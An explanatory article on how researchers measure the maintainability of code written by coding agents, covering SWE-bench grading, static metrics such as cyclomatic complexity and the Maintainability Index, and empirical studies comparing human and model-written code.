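# Measuring the maintainability of model-written code in long-lived codebases

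## What maintainability is and what a single test run leaves out

Maintainability is how easily whoever works on a piece of software next can change it correctly. Most programs that people use need later changes, because users report faults and because tax rules and file formats change. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic estimate that this later work makes up 60% to 80% of a software system's lifetime cost. Coding agents now do a growing share of it. These are language models that use tools to read, edit and run code in a repository, the folder that holds a project's files and their recorded history.

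Developers of coding agents mostly judge them by tests. Passing them shows that the program currently behaves correctly in the cases the tests cover. The agent may still have left code that makes later tasks harder, and over the past few years researchers have developed various ways to detect this.

### Maintainability and technical debt

The usual definition of maintainability comes from ISO/IEC 25010, the international standard for describing software quality. Its second edition, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), defines it as a product's capability to be modified "by the intended maintainers with effectiveness and efficiency", as quoted by the software-architecture site arc42. The standard divides product quality into nine characteristics. Accurate results fall under functional suitability, which is separate from maintainability, so a program can do well on one and badly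 on the other.

The standard divides maintainability into five parts. Modularity means that maintainers can change one component with little effect on the others. Reusability means that a component can be used in more than one system. Analysability is how well maintainers can find out what a proposed change would affect or where a fault comes from. Modifiability is how far they can change the product without adding defects or lowering its quality. Testability is how easily they can set criteria for the product and check that it meets them.

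The words "intended maintainers" are important. In a technical report quoted by arc42, Kazman and colleagues measure maintainability as the work it takes to modify, test and maintain software, and add that this measure may depend on the maintainer's skill and knowledge. The standard's notes allow maintainability to be read either as an inherent capability of the product or as the quality that maintainers experience when they work on it. Researchers who take the first reading use static metrics, which a tool computes from source code without running it. One example is cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a piece of code. Researchers who take the second reading have to observe a maintainer working on the code.

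Technical debt is a closely related idea. Ward Cunningham introduced the metaphor at the OOPSLA conference in 1992, according to his list of *Papers, Talks and Position Statements*, in an experience report on a large financial application called WyCash. *Managing Technical Debt*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, quotes him as saying, "Shipping first-time code is like going into debt." The team borrows time by shipping earlier with code that does not yet fit the problem well. It repays the loan by rewriting the code, and until then the interest is the extra effort that every change takes. Cunningham thought that a little debt speeds development if the team repays it promptly, but causes trouble if the team does not.

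In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term for the extra work that a coding agent's change can create later, even though it satisfies an immediate requirement. The debt metaphor is weakest on the point that matters most for measurement, because developers, unlike a bank's borrowers, are not told how much they owe. The extra work becomes visible only when somebody attempts the next change and has some idea of how much effort it should have taken.

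### How SWE-bench grades a patch

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the best-known protocol for scoring coding agents, does not include a later change to the code an agent writes. Its 2,294 tasks come from 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers review before merging. They selected the merged ones that resolved an issue (a bug report or a feature request) and also changed the project's test files. They then ran those tests with and without the rest of the pull request, and kept only the candidates in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

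To run a task, an evaluator restores the repository to a snapshot from just before the developers' fix. The average snapshot has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, not counting tests. The model receives the snapshot and the text of the issue, which averages 195 words. It does not receive the tests used to grade its answer, which are called hidden tests. It returns a patch, a file that specifies which lines to change. The evaluator applies the patch to the snapshot and runs two sets of tests.

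Fail-to-pass tests fail before the change and must pass after it, which shows that the new behaviour works. Pass-to-pass tests pass before the change and must still pass after it, which shows that the old behaviour survives. If one of them now fails, the patch has caused a regression: it has broken something that used to work. Pan and colleagues write the conditions that the developers' own patch must meet in a compact form. With S for the code before that patch and S′ for the code after it:

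fail-to-pass: T(S) = Fail and T(S′) = Pass

pass-to-pass: T(S) = T(S′) = Pass

Every SWE-bench task has at least one fail-to-pass test, and 40% have two or more. A median of 51 further tests per task check that existing behaviour still works. The model resolves a task only if all of these tests pass, and its resolve rate is the share of tasks it resolves. The evaluator does not use the patch again after grading, and the next task starts from code that human developers wrote.

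SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench from 2024 that engineers had screened for faulty tasks, has lost its standing as a measure of the strongest models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that some tests reject correct solutions and that models reproduce reference fixes from memory. Anthropic has continued to publish its scores with a footnote about memorised problems, according to Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026).

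Better tests and fresh tasks would fix those faults but would still not measure maintainability. Chen and colleagues note that under a protocol with one requirement and one attempt, an agent that hard-codes a brittle fix and an agent that writes clean, extensible code may both pass the same tests.

When the tests constrain the structure of the code, they tend to do so by accident. In one task that OpenAI audited, from the Python code checker pylint, the tests import a helper function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a sound fix that calls its helper something else fails. The research group Epoch AI runs its own version of the benchmark, with a prompt that tells models not to modify the tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that a model might otherwise reorganise the code in a way that is conceptually right but fails because, for example, it renamed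 a method. An agent therefore gets no credit for cleaning up code and can fail the task by doing so.

### Two exporters

A single test run can miss large differences in maintainability. In an invented example, two agents each write an exporter that saves invoices from a small billing program as a file. Both exporters pass the same ten tests. One defines the output format separately in the code for the header, line items, dates, totals and file name, while the other uses a single definition for all five.

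Now a customer asks for a different format. The exporter with the single definition needs one edit, and the other needs five. Suppose the maintainer gets each edit right 95% of the time, independently of the others, and has no second attempt. The change then succeeds 95% of the time in the first exporter and about 77% of the time (0.95⁵) in the second. For three such requests to all succeed, the probabilities are about 86% and 46%.

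In the standard's terms, the exporter spread across five places lacks modularity. The maintainer first has a problem with analysability, because they have to find all five places, and then with modifiability.

The arithmetic simplifies real work. Slips are hardly independent, because a maintainer who searches the repository for the old format's name may find all five places at once, while one who does not suspect that the fifth exists will miss it every time. Agents also run tests and repair what they find broken. With enough repairs the success rates might even be equal, but the repairs would take extra edits and checking, which a measure that counted only successes would not record.

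### What the instruments try to estimate

All of the instruments are after the same quantity, directly or through a stand-in. It is the difference in success, or in effort, on future changes between the code that an agent left behind and some reference code, with the maintainer held fixed. For a future change t, a maintainer m and a codebase c, let p(t, m, c) be the probability that m makes the change correctly. Then

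cost = average over t of [ p(t, m, reference code) − p(t, m, code left behind) ]

With the format change as the only t, p is 0.95 for the one-place exporter, which is the reference, and 0.77 for the five-place exporter, a difference of 18 percentage points. To measure effort, a researcher replaces p with hours, edits or tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and reverses the subtraction. A follow-on task is a change to existing code that a researcher assigns to make these measurements. Static metrics don't use follow-on tasks, so their value as measures of this difference depends on how well they predict the results of such tasks.

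To calculate a number with the formula, someone must choose the future changes, the maintainer and the reference code, and each choice can alter the result.

The gap depends on which change is requested. If the customer had asked for a new tax rate, and both exporters get their totals from the same billing code, neither exporter would need an edit and the gap would be zero. Code is easy to change in some ways and hard to change in others, depending on what its author kept together. Researchers can use the changes that a real project went on to make or write their own, and either way the finding holds for the kind of change they picked.

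The choice of maintainer matters at least as much. A maintainer who gets each edit right 99% of the time would succeed on about 95% of attempts with the five-place exporter and 99% with the other, a gap of 4 points. At 80% per edit, the success rates on the same code would be 33% and 80%, a gap of 47 points. Kazman and colleagues' caution about skill matters here because coding agents improve from one month to the next. The effort that researchers measured with last year's agent may overstate what this year's agent needs, and it may never have been accurate for a human colleague.

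How maintainable code looks depends on the reference. The exporter with the format in five places looks bad beside the one-place version, but fairly good beside a third with the format in ten places, where the change would succeed about 60% of the time. The reference might be what the project's developers wrote, what another agent wrote, or the same codebase before the agent arrived. The earlier codebase is always available, but comparing against it doesn't isolate the agent's effect. One of the laws of software evolution that the computer scientist Meir Lehman set out from the 1970s onward holds that a system under continual change grows more complex unless somebody works to prevent it. Chen and colleagues cite Lehman's laws for the general point that software quality degrades as maintenance goes on. Lehman was describing systems that people wrote, decades before coding agents existed. So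 if a codebase gets harder to change over six months of an agent's work, some of that would probably have happened whoever did the work, and only a comparison with other developers or agents can show how much.

### Why a later task fails

When an agent fails a follow-on task in this comparison, the code it started from, called its inherited code, is only one possible cause. The task may be so hard that the agent would have failed from any starting point. Some earlier behaviour may already be broken, so that the agent starts with an inherited test failure, meaning a test of an earlier task that fails before the new work begins. Or the inherited code may work and pass every earlier test but still be hard to change.

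With the exporters, a hard task might be adding a format whose specification runs to hundreds of pages. Broken behaviour might be a date that an earlier agent got wrong and that now spoils the new format's output too. Resistance to change comes from the five scattered places in the code. Pan and colleagues call this last source code debt and separate it from inherited test failures because the remedies differ. To reduce code debt, agents would have to organise their code better, while to reduce inherited failures they would have to stop breaking things or repair what they broke before moving on. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, gives an agent the same later task from two different starting codebases to tell these sources of difficulty apart.

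Some of this sorting is straightforward. If the agent also fails when it starts from the reference code, the difficulty of the task is enough to explain the failure. If an earlier test fails before the follow-on task begins, the behaviour was already broken. But that second check catches only what the tests cover, and they can miss a lot. In July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examined SWE-Bench Pro, which the company had recommended as a replacement for Verified, and withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the fault that human reviewers chose most often was low coverage, meaning that the tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix can pass. If the remaining bug makes the next agent fail, an evaluator will probably conclude that the code is hard to change,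 although the behaviour was wrong from the start.

The opposite misattribution can also occur, because a scattered design can itself lead to broken behaviour. A maintainer who updates the format in four places but misses the fifth leaves the exporter partly broken. The next task starts from that exporter. If it fails, the evaluator finds an inherited test failure and records broken behaviour as the cause, omitting the scattered design that led to the mistake.

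## Maintainability scores computed from source code

Researchers who use static metrics don't have to work out why a later task failed. The metrics are also quick to compute, so the largest comparisons of human and model code rely on them. Each classical metric counts a feature, such as branches or repeated passages, that its inventor thought would make code harder to change.

### Branches, tokens and nesting

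Three of the metrics are simple enough to calculate by hand. The function below could come from the invented billing program with the two exporters. It adds up the prices on an invoice, including tax on the taxable items.

```python
def total(items, rate):
    result = 0
    for item in items:
        if item.taxable and rate > 0:
            result += item.price * (1 + rate)
        else:
            result += item.price
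    return result
```

McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, wanted a way to divide programs into modules that people could test and maintain. Limits on length did not achieve this. A 50-line program made of 25 consecutive if-statements is short, but it can have 33.5 million distinct paths. McCabe's cyclomatic complexity treats a program as a graph, with a node for each block of code that runs straight through and an edge for each possible move from one block to the next. For e edges, n nodes and p separate graphs (one for a single function), the complexity is

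v = e − n + 2p

This is the number of linearly independent paths, the basic routes that combine to form all the others. The invoice function has seven nodes: the first assignment, the loop test, the two conditions after "if", the two additions and the return. Nine edges connect them, so v = 9 − 7 + 2 = 4. A quicker method is to count the conditions and add one. McCabe counts both halves of a compound condition because "if a and b" works the same way as one if-statement inside another.

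Programmers on McCabe's projects had to split or rewrite any module that scored above 10, a limit he called "reasonable, but not magical". He made an exception for long lists of independent cases, which score high even though each case is simple.

A hundred extra lines without a branch leave cyclomatic complexity unchanged. Halstead volume, which the computer scientist Maurice Halstead introduced in 1977, does register them. Halstead treated a program as a string of operators and operands, roughly the symbols that do something and the things they do it to. If N is the total number of these tokens and η the number of different ones, the volume is

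V = N log₂ η

or about the number of bits needed to write the program down when every token takes the same space. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, count keywords, symbols and punctuation as operators, and names and literal values as operands. By that rule the invoice function has 25 operators and 20 operands, with 17 and 9 different ones, so V = 45 × log₂ 26, or about 212.

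A tool that ignored brackets, commas, colons and dots would count only 33 tokens of 21 kinds and compute a volume of about 145. Heitlager, Kuipers and Visser (2007), in *A Practical Model for Measuring Maintainability*, object that languages such as Java and C# have no agreed definition of an operator. Volumes from different tools are therefore hard to compare.

Neither metric accounts for how deeply branches are nested. SonarSource, which makes the code checker SonarQube, introduced cognitive complexity to do so. The company holds that McCabe's measure works well for testability but not for maintainability. SonarSource's *Cognitive Complexity* (2016) gives three scoring rules: the score rises by one for each break in the linear flow of the code, it rises further when such breaks are nested, and shorthand that makes several statements readable as one does not add to it.

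In the invoice function, the loop adds 1. The if-statement adds 2, one for the break in flow and one for being inside the loop. The "else" and the "and" add 1 each, for a total of 5. The gap between the two metrics widens as nesting gets deeper. Three simple if-statements in a row have a cyclomatic complexity of 4 and a cognitive complexity of 3. If they are nested, each inside the one before, the cyclomatic complexity is still 4, but the cognitive complexity is 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

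In a 2018 paper, Campbell examined whether open-source developers accepted the issues that the metric raised. Their responses show whether they agree with the score, but not whether low-scoring code takes less time to change.

### Coupling, cohesion and duplicated code

A simple function can have complicated connections to the rest of the program. In 1994 Shyam Chidamber and Chris Kemerer published six metrics for object-oriented programs, in which programmers group data and the functions that use it (methods) into classes.

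Three of the six concern a class's methods and its ties to other classes. Coupling between objects (CBO) is the number of other classes that a class uses or that use it. Response for a class (RFC) counts the methods that could run when other code calls the class, which are its own methods and those they call directly. Weighted methods per class (WMC) adds up the complexity of the class's methods. Two more describe inheritance, in which one class takes on the features of another. Depth of inheritance tree (DIT) is the number of levels above a class, and number of children counts the classes directly below it.

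The sixth, lack of cohesion in methods, is meant to detect classes that do several unrelated jobs. It is the number of pairs of methods that share no data, minus the number of pairs that share some, with a minimum of zero. Suppose an invoice class has four methods, two that use the tax rate and two that use the printer settings. Of the six possible pairs, two share data and four do not, so the score is 2. If the class were split into one for tax and one for printing, each new class would score zero.

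Duplicated code matters because a maintainer who changes one copy has to find the others. Heitlager and colleagues, who assessed software for a Dutch consultancy, measured duplication as the percentage of code in blocks of at least six lines that occur more than once, ignoring indentation. On their scale, a well-designed system has no more than 5% duplication, and they considered the erosion of the code out of control above 20%.

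None of these metrics would necessarily reveal the problem with the exporter that defines its format in five places. If each definition is a single line, it adds no branches and is too short for the six-line rule. If the five parts are separate classes, this exporter may even get a better coupling score than one with a single shared definition, because all five classes would depend on that definition.

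### The Maintainability Index

Paul Oman and Jack Hagemeister combined several such counts into a single score, the Maintainability Index, in 1992. Van Deursen (2014), in *Think Twice Before Using the “Maintainability Index”*, describes how they arrived at it. They took a number of Hewlett-Packard systems in C and Pascal, of 1,000 to 10,000 lines each, and engineers rated the maintainability of each system from 1 to 100. They then calculated 40 metrics for the systems and used regression analysis to find the combination that best fitted the ratings. Don Coleman and colleagues, Oman among them, presented a refined version in the magazine *Computer* in 1994. In its usual form the index is

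MI = 171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 CC − 16.2 ln LOC

where V is Halstead volume, CC is cyclomatic complexity and LOC is lines of code, each averaged over the modules of the system. A higher score is supposed to mean code that is easier to maintain. Microsoft's programming environment Visual Studio multiplies the result by 100/171 and replaces negative values with zero, so that the scale runs from 0 to 100. The invoice function scores about 109, or 63 on the rescaled version.

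A larger function, with a volume of 1,000, a cyclomatic complexity of 10 and 100 lines, scores about 58, or 34 rescaled. Suppose a programmer splits it into two functions, each with 50 lines and a volume of 500. A function's complexity is its number of conditions plus one, so dividing the nine conditions between two functions gives an average complexity of 5.5. The index rises to about 74, or 43 rescaled, with no change in behaviour.

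Almost all of the gain comes from the reduction in size. Halving both volume and length adds (5.2 + 16.2) × ln 2, or about 15 points on the original scale, whatever the function's original length. The drop in complexity adds only 1 point. Adding about 64 conditions to a function would lower its score as much as doubling its volume and length.

Whether the cut helped a maintainer depends on where the programmer made it. If one half calculates the tax and the other prints the invoice, a maintainer can probably change either without reading the other. If the cut falls in the middle of the tax calculation, the index is the same, but the maintainer has to read both halves and keep track of the values that pass between them.

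Averaging also lets a programmer raise the score without changing the difficult code. A program with one function of complexity 40 and nine of complexity 1 has an average complexity of 4.9. Adding ten trivial functions that each return a stored value lowers the average to just under 3, although the complex function is unchanged. Heitlager and colleagues point out that real systems also have very many trivial functions and a few extremely complex ones, and that the complex ones tend to cause the trouble. They therefore reported the share of a system's lines in functions with a complexity of 11 to 20, 21 to 50, and above 50. Trivial functions change those shares much less than they change the average, because they contain so few lines.

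The index's thresholds have also changed. The 1994 article set the boundaries at 85 and 65 on the original scale, while Visual Studio rates scores of 20 or more on its own scale as highly maintainable. Van Deursen could find no justification for the newer figures. A Visual Studio score of 20 equals about 34 on the original scale, so the uncut function, which scores 58 on the original scale, falls in the worst band of 1994 and the best band in Visual Studio.

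An optional fourth term, 50 sin √(2.46 COM), adds points for the share of lines that are comments. If that share is entered as a fraction, comments on a tenth of the lines add about 24 points, more than the cut. Heitlager and colleagues found in their consulting work that the number of comment lines was generally unrelated to maintainability, partly because many of those lines were commented-out code.

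Van Deursen advises developers to look at lines of code instead, because every component of the index rises with size. Shepperd had already argued in *A critique of cyclomatic complexity as a software metric* that, for a large class of software, McCabe's measure is no more than a proxy for length. Researchers still compute the index for agents' code, as Chen and colleagues do in *SWE-CI*. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) decided against the index and instead track redundant code and the concentration of complexity separately, because either can get worse without the other.

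### Model-written code in real repositories

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, applied 77 code-level metrics to code that developers had attributed to a model. They found this code by searching GitHub for comments such as "by ChatGPT", covering 11 tools and files dated up to the end of 2025. They filtered out mentions in which the tool had not written the code, then identified the function or file each remaining comment referred to. When they checked samples by hand, 87 of 100 functions and 98 of 100 files were correct.

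For each piece of model-written code, the study looked for up to two human-written pieces in the same repository and language. The human code came from a stable period before the repository's first visible use of AI and, where possible, was within 20% of the model-written code's length. The model-written code in the final comparison consists of 36,855 functions and similar units and 7,471 whole files.

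The structural differences were small. Nesting depth, the number of decision points and the graph of which functions call which did not differ significantly. Most of the Halstead measures did, but in a sample this large even a trivial gap is statistically significant. Mao and colleagues therefore also report Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. By convention a d of 0.2 is small, and few of the structural differences they found seem large enough to matter in practice.

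The results for classes vary by language. Human-written C++ classes had deeper inheritance than model-written ones, with a d of 0.22. In Java, none of the class metrics differed significantly. In Python, human-written classes scored slightly higher on WMC, CBO and RFC, and model-written classes scored slightly higher on DIT, with d between 0.06 and 0.13.

The gap in duplication was much larger and favoured the models. Duplicates made up 27.57% of lines in the human code and 14.29% in the model-written code, and nearly all of the difference came from copies in separate files. The human group had more chances to contain matching files because it included up to two pieces for each model-written piece. When Mao and colleagues repeated the analysis with one human piece for each model-written piece, the human code still had more duplication across files.

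That worry about group size suggests that the clone detector compared files only within each group. If so, it would miss a model's copy of a function that a human had already written elsewhere in the repository. A tool that matches text would also miss a model's differently worded version of an existing helper function. In either case, a maintainer would have two versions to update, so the lower figure for models is weaker evidence of good design than it looks.

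Mao and colleagues also ran CodeQL, a tool that searches code for suspicious patterns. Its most common alerts were for unused values and code that never runs, which maintainers have to read for no benefit. Model-written code produced fewer alerts overall than human code (10.04 per thousand lines, compared with 13.56), but it produced more in C and about as many in C# and JavaScript.

The files in both groups had about the same number of lines because the researchers had matched them for length. The matching also affects the other structural results, because volume and cyclomatic complexity mostly rise with length, so two groups of equally long functions will usually have similar scores. Mao and colleagues suggest another reason for the similarity, that developers revise a model's suggestions until they fit the surrounding code.

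### The same functions without matching for size

Improta and colleagues did not match human and model code for size, and found large differences between them. They took 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C from open-source projects and had three models write their own versions from each function's signature and description. The models were fairly old, including GPT-3.5-turbo for Python and Java. Each cell in the table gives the human average, then the average of the three models. The index is on the 0–100 scale.

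| Language | Lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Halstead volume | Maintainability Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 12.8 / 6.6 | 4.0 / 2.5 | 611 / 274 | 60.6 / 68.5 |
| Java | 14.1 / 7.8 | 3.7 / 2.2 | 602 / 297 | 59.8 / 66.7 |
| C | 26.4 / 11.4 | 6.0 / 3.3 | 1,030 / 400 | 52.1 / 62.2 |

The models do better on every measure in the table, and the index adds no information beyond the other three. Putting the Python averages into its formula gives a gap of about 9 points, close to the reported 7.9. About 6 of those 9 points come from the number of lines alone. Improta and colleagues, who report the 7.9 figure, warn against treating the higher index as a sign of quality. They think the human functions are probably longer because they contain error handling, edge cases and input checks that the models left out and that a maintainer may later have to add.

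Matching for size has the opposite weakness. If an agent wrote 200 lines for a job that needed 100, its code would be compared with a 200-line human file and look normal, although maintainers would have twice as much to read. To avoid both problems, a study would have to compare code that does the same job equally completely and count any extra length against it, which neither of these two studies does.

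The size of the gap between human and model code also depends partly on which model a researcher picks. In C, functions written by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B had an average cyclomatic complexity of 4.7, not far below the 6.0 for human-written functions, while DeepSeek-Coder's averaged 2.0. When Improta and colleagues gave gpt-oss 2,000 of the Python and Java tasks, it wrote longer functions than GPT-3.5-turbo had.

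### Contest problems and differences between agents

In an earlier comparison, the result changed direction as the tasks got harder. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (Molison, Moraes and colleagues, 2025) used SonarQube to compare human answers to Python problems from programming-contest websites with those of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. SonarQube flags code smells, which are patterns that suggest code will be hard to understand or change. With a plain prompt, the odds of a code smell in the model's answers to introductory problems were 3.57 times the human odds. The ratio was 1.3 for interview-level problems and 0.67 for competition problems, but only the introductory figure was statistically significant.

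The model's introductory answers had more smells than the human ones, but SonarQube estimated that an average issue would take 3.75 minutes to fix in the model's answers and 7.20 minutes in the human ones. Which code is more maintainable therefore depends on whether one compares the number of issues or the average time to fix one. The times are the tool's estimates, not measurements of how long anyone took.

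The human solutions in this comparison also set a low standard for maintainability. People write contest solutions to pass the judges' tests, usually under time pressure, and seldom expect anyone to maintain them. SonarQube reported a critical issue in one human solution that imported an entire standard Python module without using any of it. The import is untidy, but it would hardly slow anyone down in a script of a few lines.

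Some of the code with the fewest smells did not work. Molison and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4o on 240 of the problems, and its answers had almost no code smells at the introductory and competition levels. Only 7 of the 15 answers they ran passed, compared with 8 for the plain prompt. In a third set-up, 13 of 15 passed, but the prompts included human solutions to the same problems. The samples are tiny, but a program that omits half of what the problem asks for also has less code for SonarQube to flag.

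*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compares code from five coding agents with human code and finds differences among the agents. Claude Code nested its code to a median depth of four levels, against three for the other agents and for humans, and had the most branches per line. It also submitted much larger changes, with a median of 495 changed lines, which probably explains part of the difference. In the median change, comments made up 7.6% of the lines that Claude Code added and 6.5% of those that Copilot added. The median change from Codex, Devin or a human developer added no comments. Claude Code's comments would raise its score on versions of the Maintainability Index that include a comment term, but not on Visual Studio's version, which omits that term.

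## Whether source-code scores predict the effort of later changes

A maintainability score is useful only if code with a good score takes less work to change. To test this, researchers have to time people as they change code with known scores. Doing this with professional developers is expensive, so such studies are rare, and one of the most thorough had only six participants.

### Four versions of one system

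Four contractors separately built the same web-based information system, mostly in Java, at costs between €18,000 and €61,000. The four versions ran side by side for two years, until the underlying platform changed and all of them needed adapting. Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort*, used the adaptation work as an experiment because the systems did the same job but differed in design.

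The researchers hired six developers from Czech and Polish software companies, chosen from a pool of 65 based on an earlier programming test. Each developer did three tasks on one system and then repeated them on a second. Two tasks adapted the system to a new platform, and the third added reports users had requested. A plug-in recorded how many seconds each developer spent on each file. Between them, the six modified 298 of the 379 Java files.

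Two tools counted 12 kinds of code smell in the files as they stood before the work began. These included God Class, a class that takes on too many responsibilities; Feature Envy, a method that uses another class's data more than its own; and Shotgun Surgery, where a single change requires small edits in many places. The exporter that defines its format five times has a fault similar to Shotgun Surgery.

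The researchers then used regression to see what accounted for the time spent on each file. Every regression controlled for the developer, the system, and whether the developer was in their first or second round.

| Also included in the analysis | Variation in effort explained |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 15% |
| 12 smells | 36% |
| File size | 38% |
| 12 smells and file size | 42% |
| File size and number of changes | 58% |
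| 12 smells, file size and number of changes | 58% |

File size alone predicted maintenance effort slightly better than all 12 smells together. Files with God Class or Feature Envy took longer to maintain, but after the researchers adjusted for file size, the God Class effect was no longer statistically significant, and the Feature Envy effect was not significant after a correction for testing 12 smells at once. When they also adjusted for the number of changes, no smell was significantly associated with more effort. Files with Refused Bequest, a smell in which a class does not need everything it inherits, took less time.

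The adjustment for the number of changes is questionable. Sjøberg and colleagues counted how often developers revised a file during the tasks and treated the count as a sign of the quality of the developers' work. But a maintainer who misses one of five scattered places has to revise the code again, so code that is hard to change can itself cause extra revisions. Adding file size to the analysis lowered the coefficient for Shotgun Surgery, where a positive number means more effort, only from 0.66 to 0.57, but adding the number of changes lowered it to 0.11. The first two estimates were at best borderline significant, so they don't establish that the smell is harmful. Still, the drop to 0.11 suggests that the analysis may have removed part of the extra effort it was meant to detect.

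Recording time by file creates a similar problem, because a smell in one file can slow down work in another. These tasks were also the first major changes to fairly small systems, and Sjøberg and colleagues accept that smells might start to matter only after several rounds of maintenance.

*Questioning software maintenance metrics* (Sjøberg, Anda and Mockus, 2012), an earlier paper on the same work, compared whole systems instead of files. It computed the Maintainability Index, a set of structural measures, two code smells and size for four systems, and found that the metrics were inconsistent with one another. Only size and low cohesion were strongly linked to extra effort. Adjusted for how many developers were on their second round, the average effort was 39 hours for the largest system (about 30,400 lines) and 17 hours for the smallest (about 10,400 lines). With only four systems, though,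 one unusual design could change the ranking of the metrics.

### How class size can create an apparent effect

Class size can make a useless metric look predictive. El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999) illustrate this in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* with an invented program of 220 classes, half large and half small. They ask whether classes with high coupling, meaning many ties to other classes, are more likely to contain a fault. The odds ratio in the table is the odds of a fault in a highly coupled class divided by the odds in a loosely coupled one.

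| Classes | High coupling: faulty / not | Low coupling: faulty / not | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 220 | 91 / 19 | 19 / 91 | 22.9 |
| 110 large | 90 / 9 | 10 / 1 | 1 |
| 110 small | 1 / 10 | 9 / 90 | 1 |

Across all the classes, the highly coupled ones have more faults because 99 of those 110 classes are large. Whatever their coupling, ten in eleven large classes have a fault, compared with one in eleven small classes.

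El Emam and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in 174 C++ classes from a telecommunications framework. Failures in actual use had exposed 192 faults in 70 of the classes. The next table gives the factor by which the odds that a class has a fault change when a metric rises by one standard deviation.

| Metric | Size ignored | Size included |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted methods per class | 1.74 | 0.80 |
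| Response for a class | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| Coupling between objects | 1.39 | 1.02 |
| Lack of cohesion in methods | 1.33 | 1.11 |

All four metrics would have passed the usual validity test if size had been ignored. Once size was included, none of them was a significant predictor, but size still was in every case.

The outcome here was faults, which are a poor guide to how long a change takes. Two of these metrics also had a correlation of 0.88 with lines of code, where 1 would be a perfect match, so it is hard to separate their effects from the effect of size. *Does class size matter?* (Tahir, Bennin and colleagues, 2021) cites later studies that question whether researchers can simply control for size.

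Controlling for size, like matching human and model code for length, hides any added effort that arises because poor design made the code longer. It can show whether a metric adds anything to a line count, but it can understate the harm a design has done.

### Evidence in favour of the metrics

Large studies of project histories find that code with bad scores has more problems. *On the diffuseness and the impact on maintainability of code smells* (2017) covers 395 releases of 30 open-source projects, with 17,350 smells that the researchers checked by hand. Classes with smells changed more often and had more faults than those without. Some of the most common smells involved long or complex code, which a line count would also tend to pick out. Frequent changes don't necessarily mean a class is hard to maintain, since developers may keep returning to it because it does something important.

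Cognitive complexity, SonarSource's score that counts breaks in the flow of code and penalises nesting, has more direct support. In *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability*, Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020) collected about 24,000 evaluations of 427 code snippets from ten earlier experiments in which people had tried to understand the code. They computed the score for each snippet and compared it with the average result for that snippet.

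The combined correlation between the score and the time people took was 0.54, which is large by the usual conventions, though individual experiments ranged from −0.03 to 0.94. People also rated higher-scoring snippets as somewhat less understandable (−0.29), and the score correlated weakly with correct answers (−0.13). Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that people compensate for difficult code by spending longer on it.

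Most participants rated a snippet, answered questions about it or worked out its output, and only one experiment asked them to find a bug. Understanding code is a large part of maintenance, but these snippets were short and mostly simple. Only two of the ten sets contained any code that scored above 15, the level at which SonarQube reports a function as too complex. The correlations are also not adjusted for snippet length, and longer snippets usually have more branches and take longer to read.

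Code Health is a commercial score that the Swedish company CodeScene sells as part of its code-analysis platform. The tool scores each file from 1 to 10 based on the number and severity of its code smells, and the company calls files at 9 or above healthy. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier validation studies. The score agreed with human judgements of maintainability better than competing metrics did, and better than the average human expert did. In research that included 39 private codebases, it was also linked to the density of defects in a file and the time developers spent on it.

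Borg and Tornhill, who work for CodeScene, also wrote those earlier studies with colleagues. Because CodeScene sells the score, independent replications would be useful. Still, development time is a much closer measure of the effort of a later change than an engineer's rating is.

### When the maintainer is a model

*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* mainly tests whether Code Health also predicts how well models edit code. Borg and colleagues took 5,000 Python solutions to programming-contest problems, half of them healthy and half scoring below 9. All were 60 to 120 lines long, passed their tests and had at least one code smell. Five medium-sized open-weight models then tried to refactor every program, that is, to improve its design without changing its behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did the same for 1,000 of them, both through a plain prompt and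 inside the coding agent Claude Code.

Each model had one attempt. The researchers then ran the program's tests and counted the refactoring as broken if any test failed. Claude Code could not run the tests itself because the researchers had switched off its command-line access.

| Model | Broken, healthy code | Broken, unhealthy code | Healthy rate ÷ unhealthy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 19.3% | 27.8% | 0.69 |
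| gpt-oss-20B | 35.9% | 47.0% | 0.76 |
| GLM-4-32B | 39.9% | 50.0% | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3% | 59.4% | 0.75 |
| Granite 4.0 Small | 53.5% | 62.8% | 0.85 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% | 0.83 |
| Claude Code | 3.8% | 5.2% | 0.73 |

The difference is clear for the five medium-sized models but not statistically significant for Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code, although their ratios are similar. With only 1,000 programs and few failures, the data for Claude Code are compatible with anything from a 59% lower risk on healthy code to a 31% higher one. Even if its ratio of 0.73 is accurate, healthy code would mean between one and two fewer broken programs per hundred.

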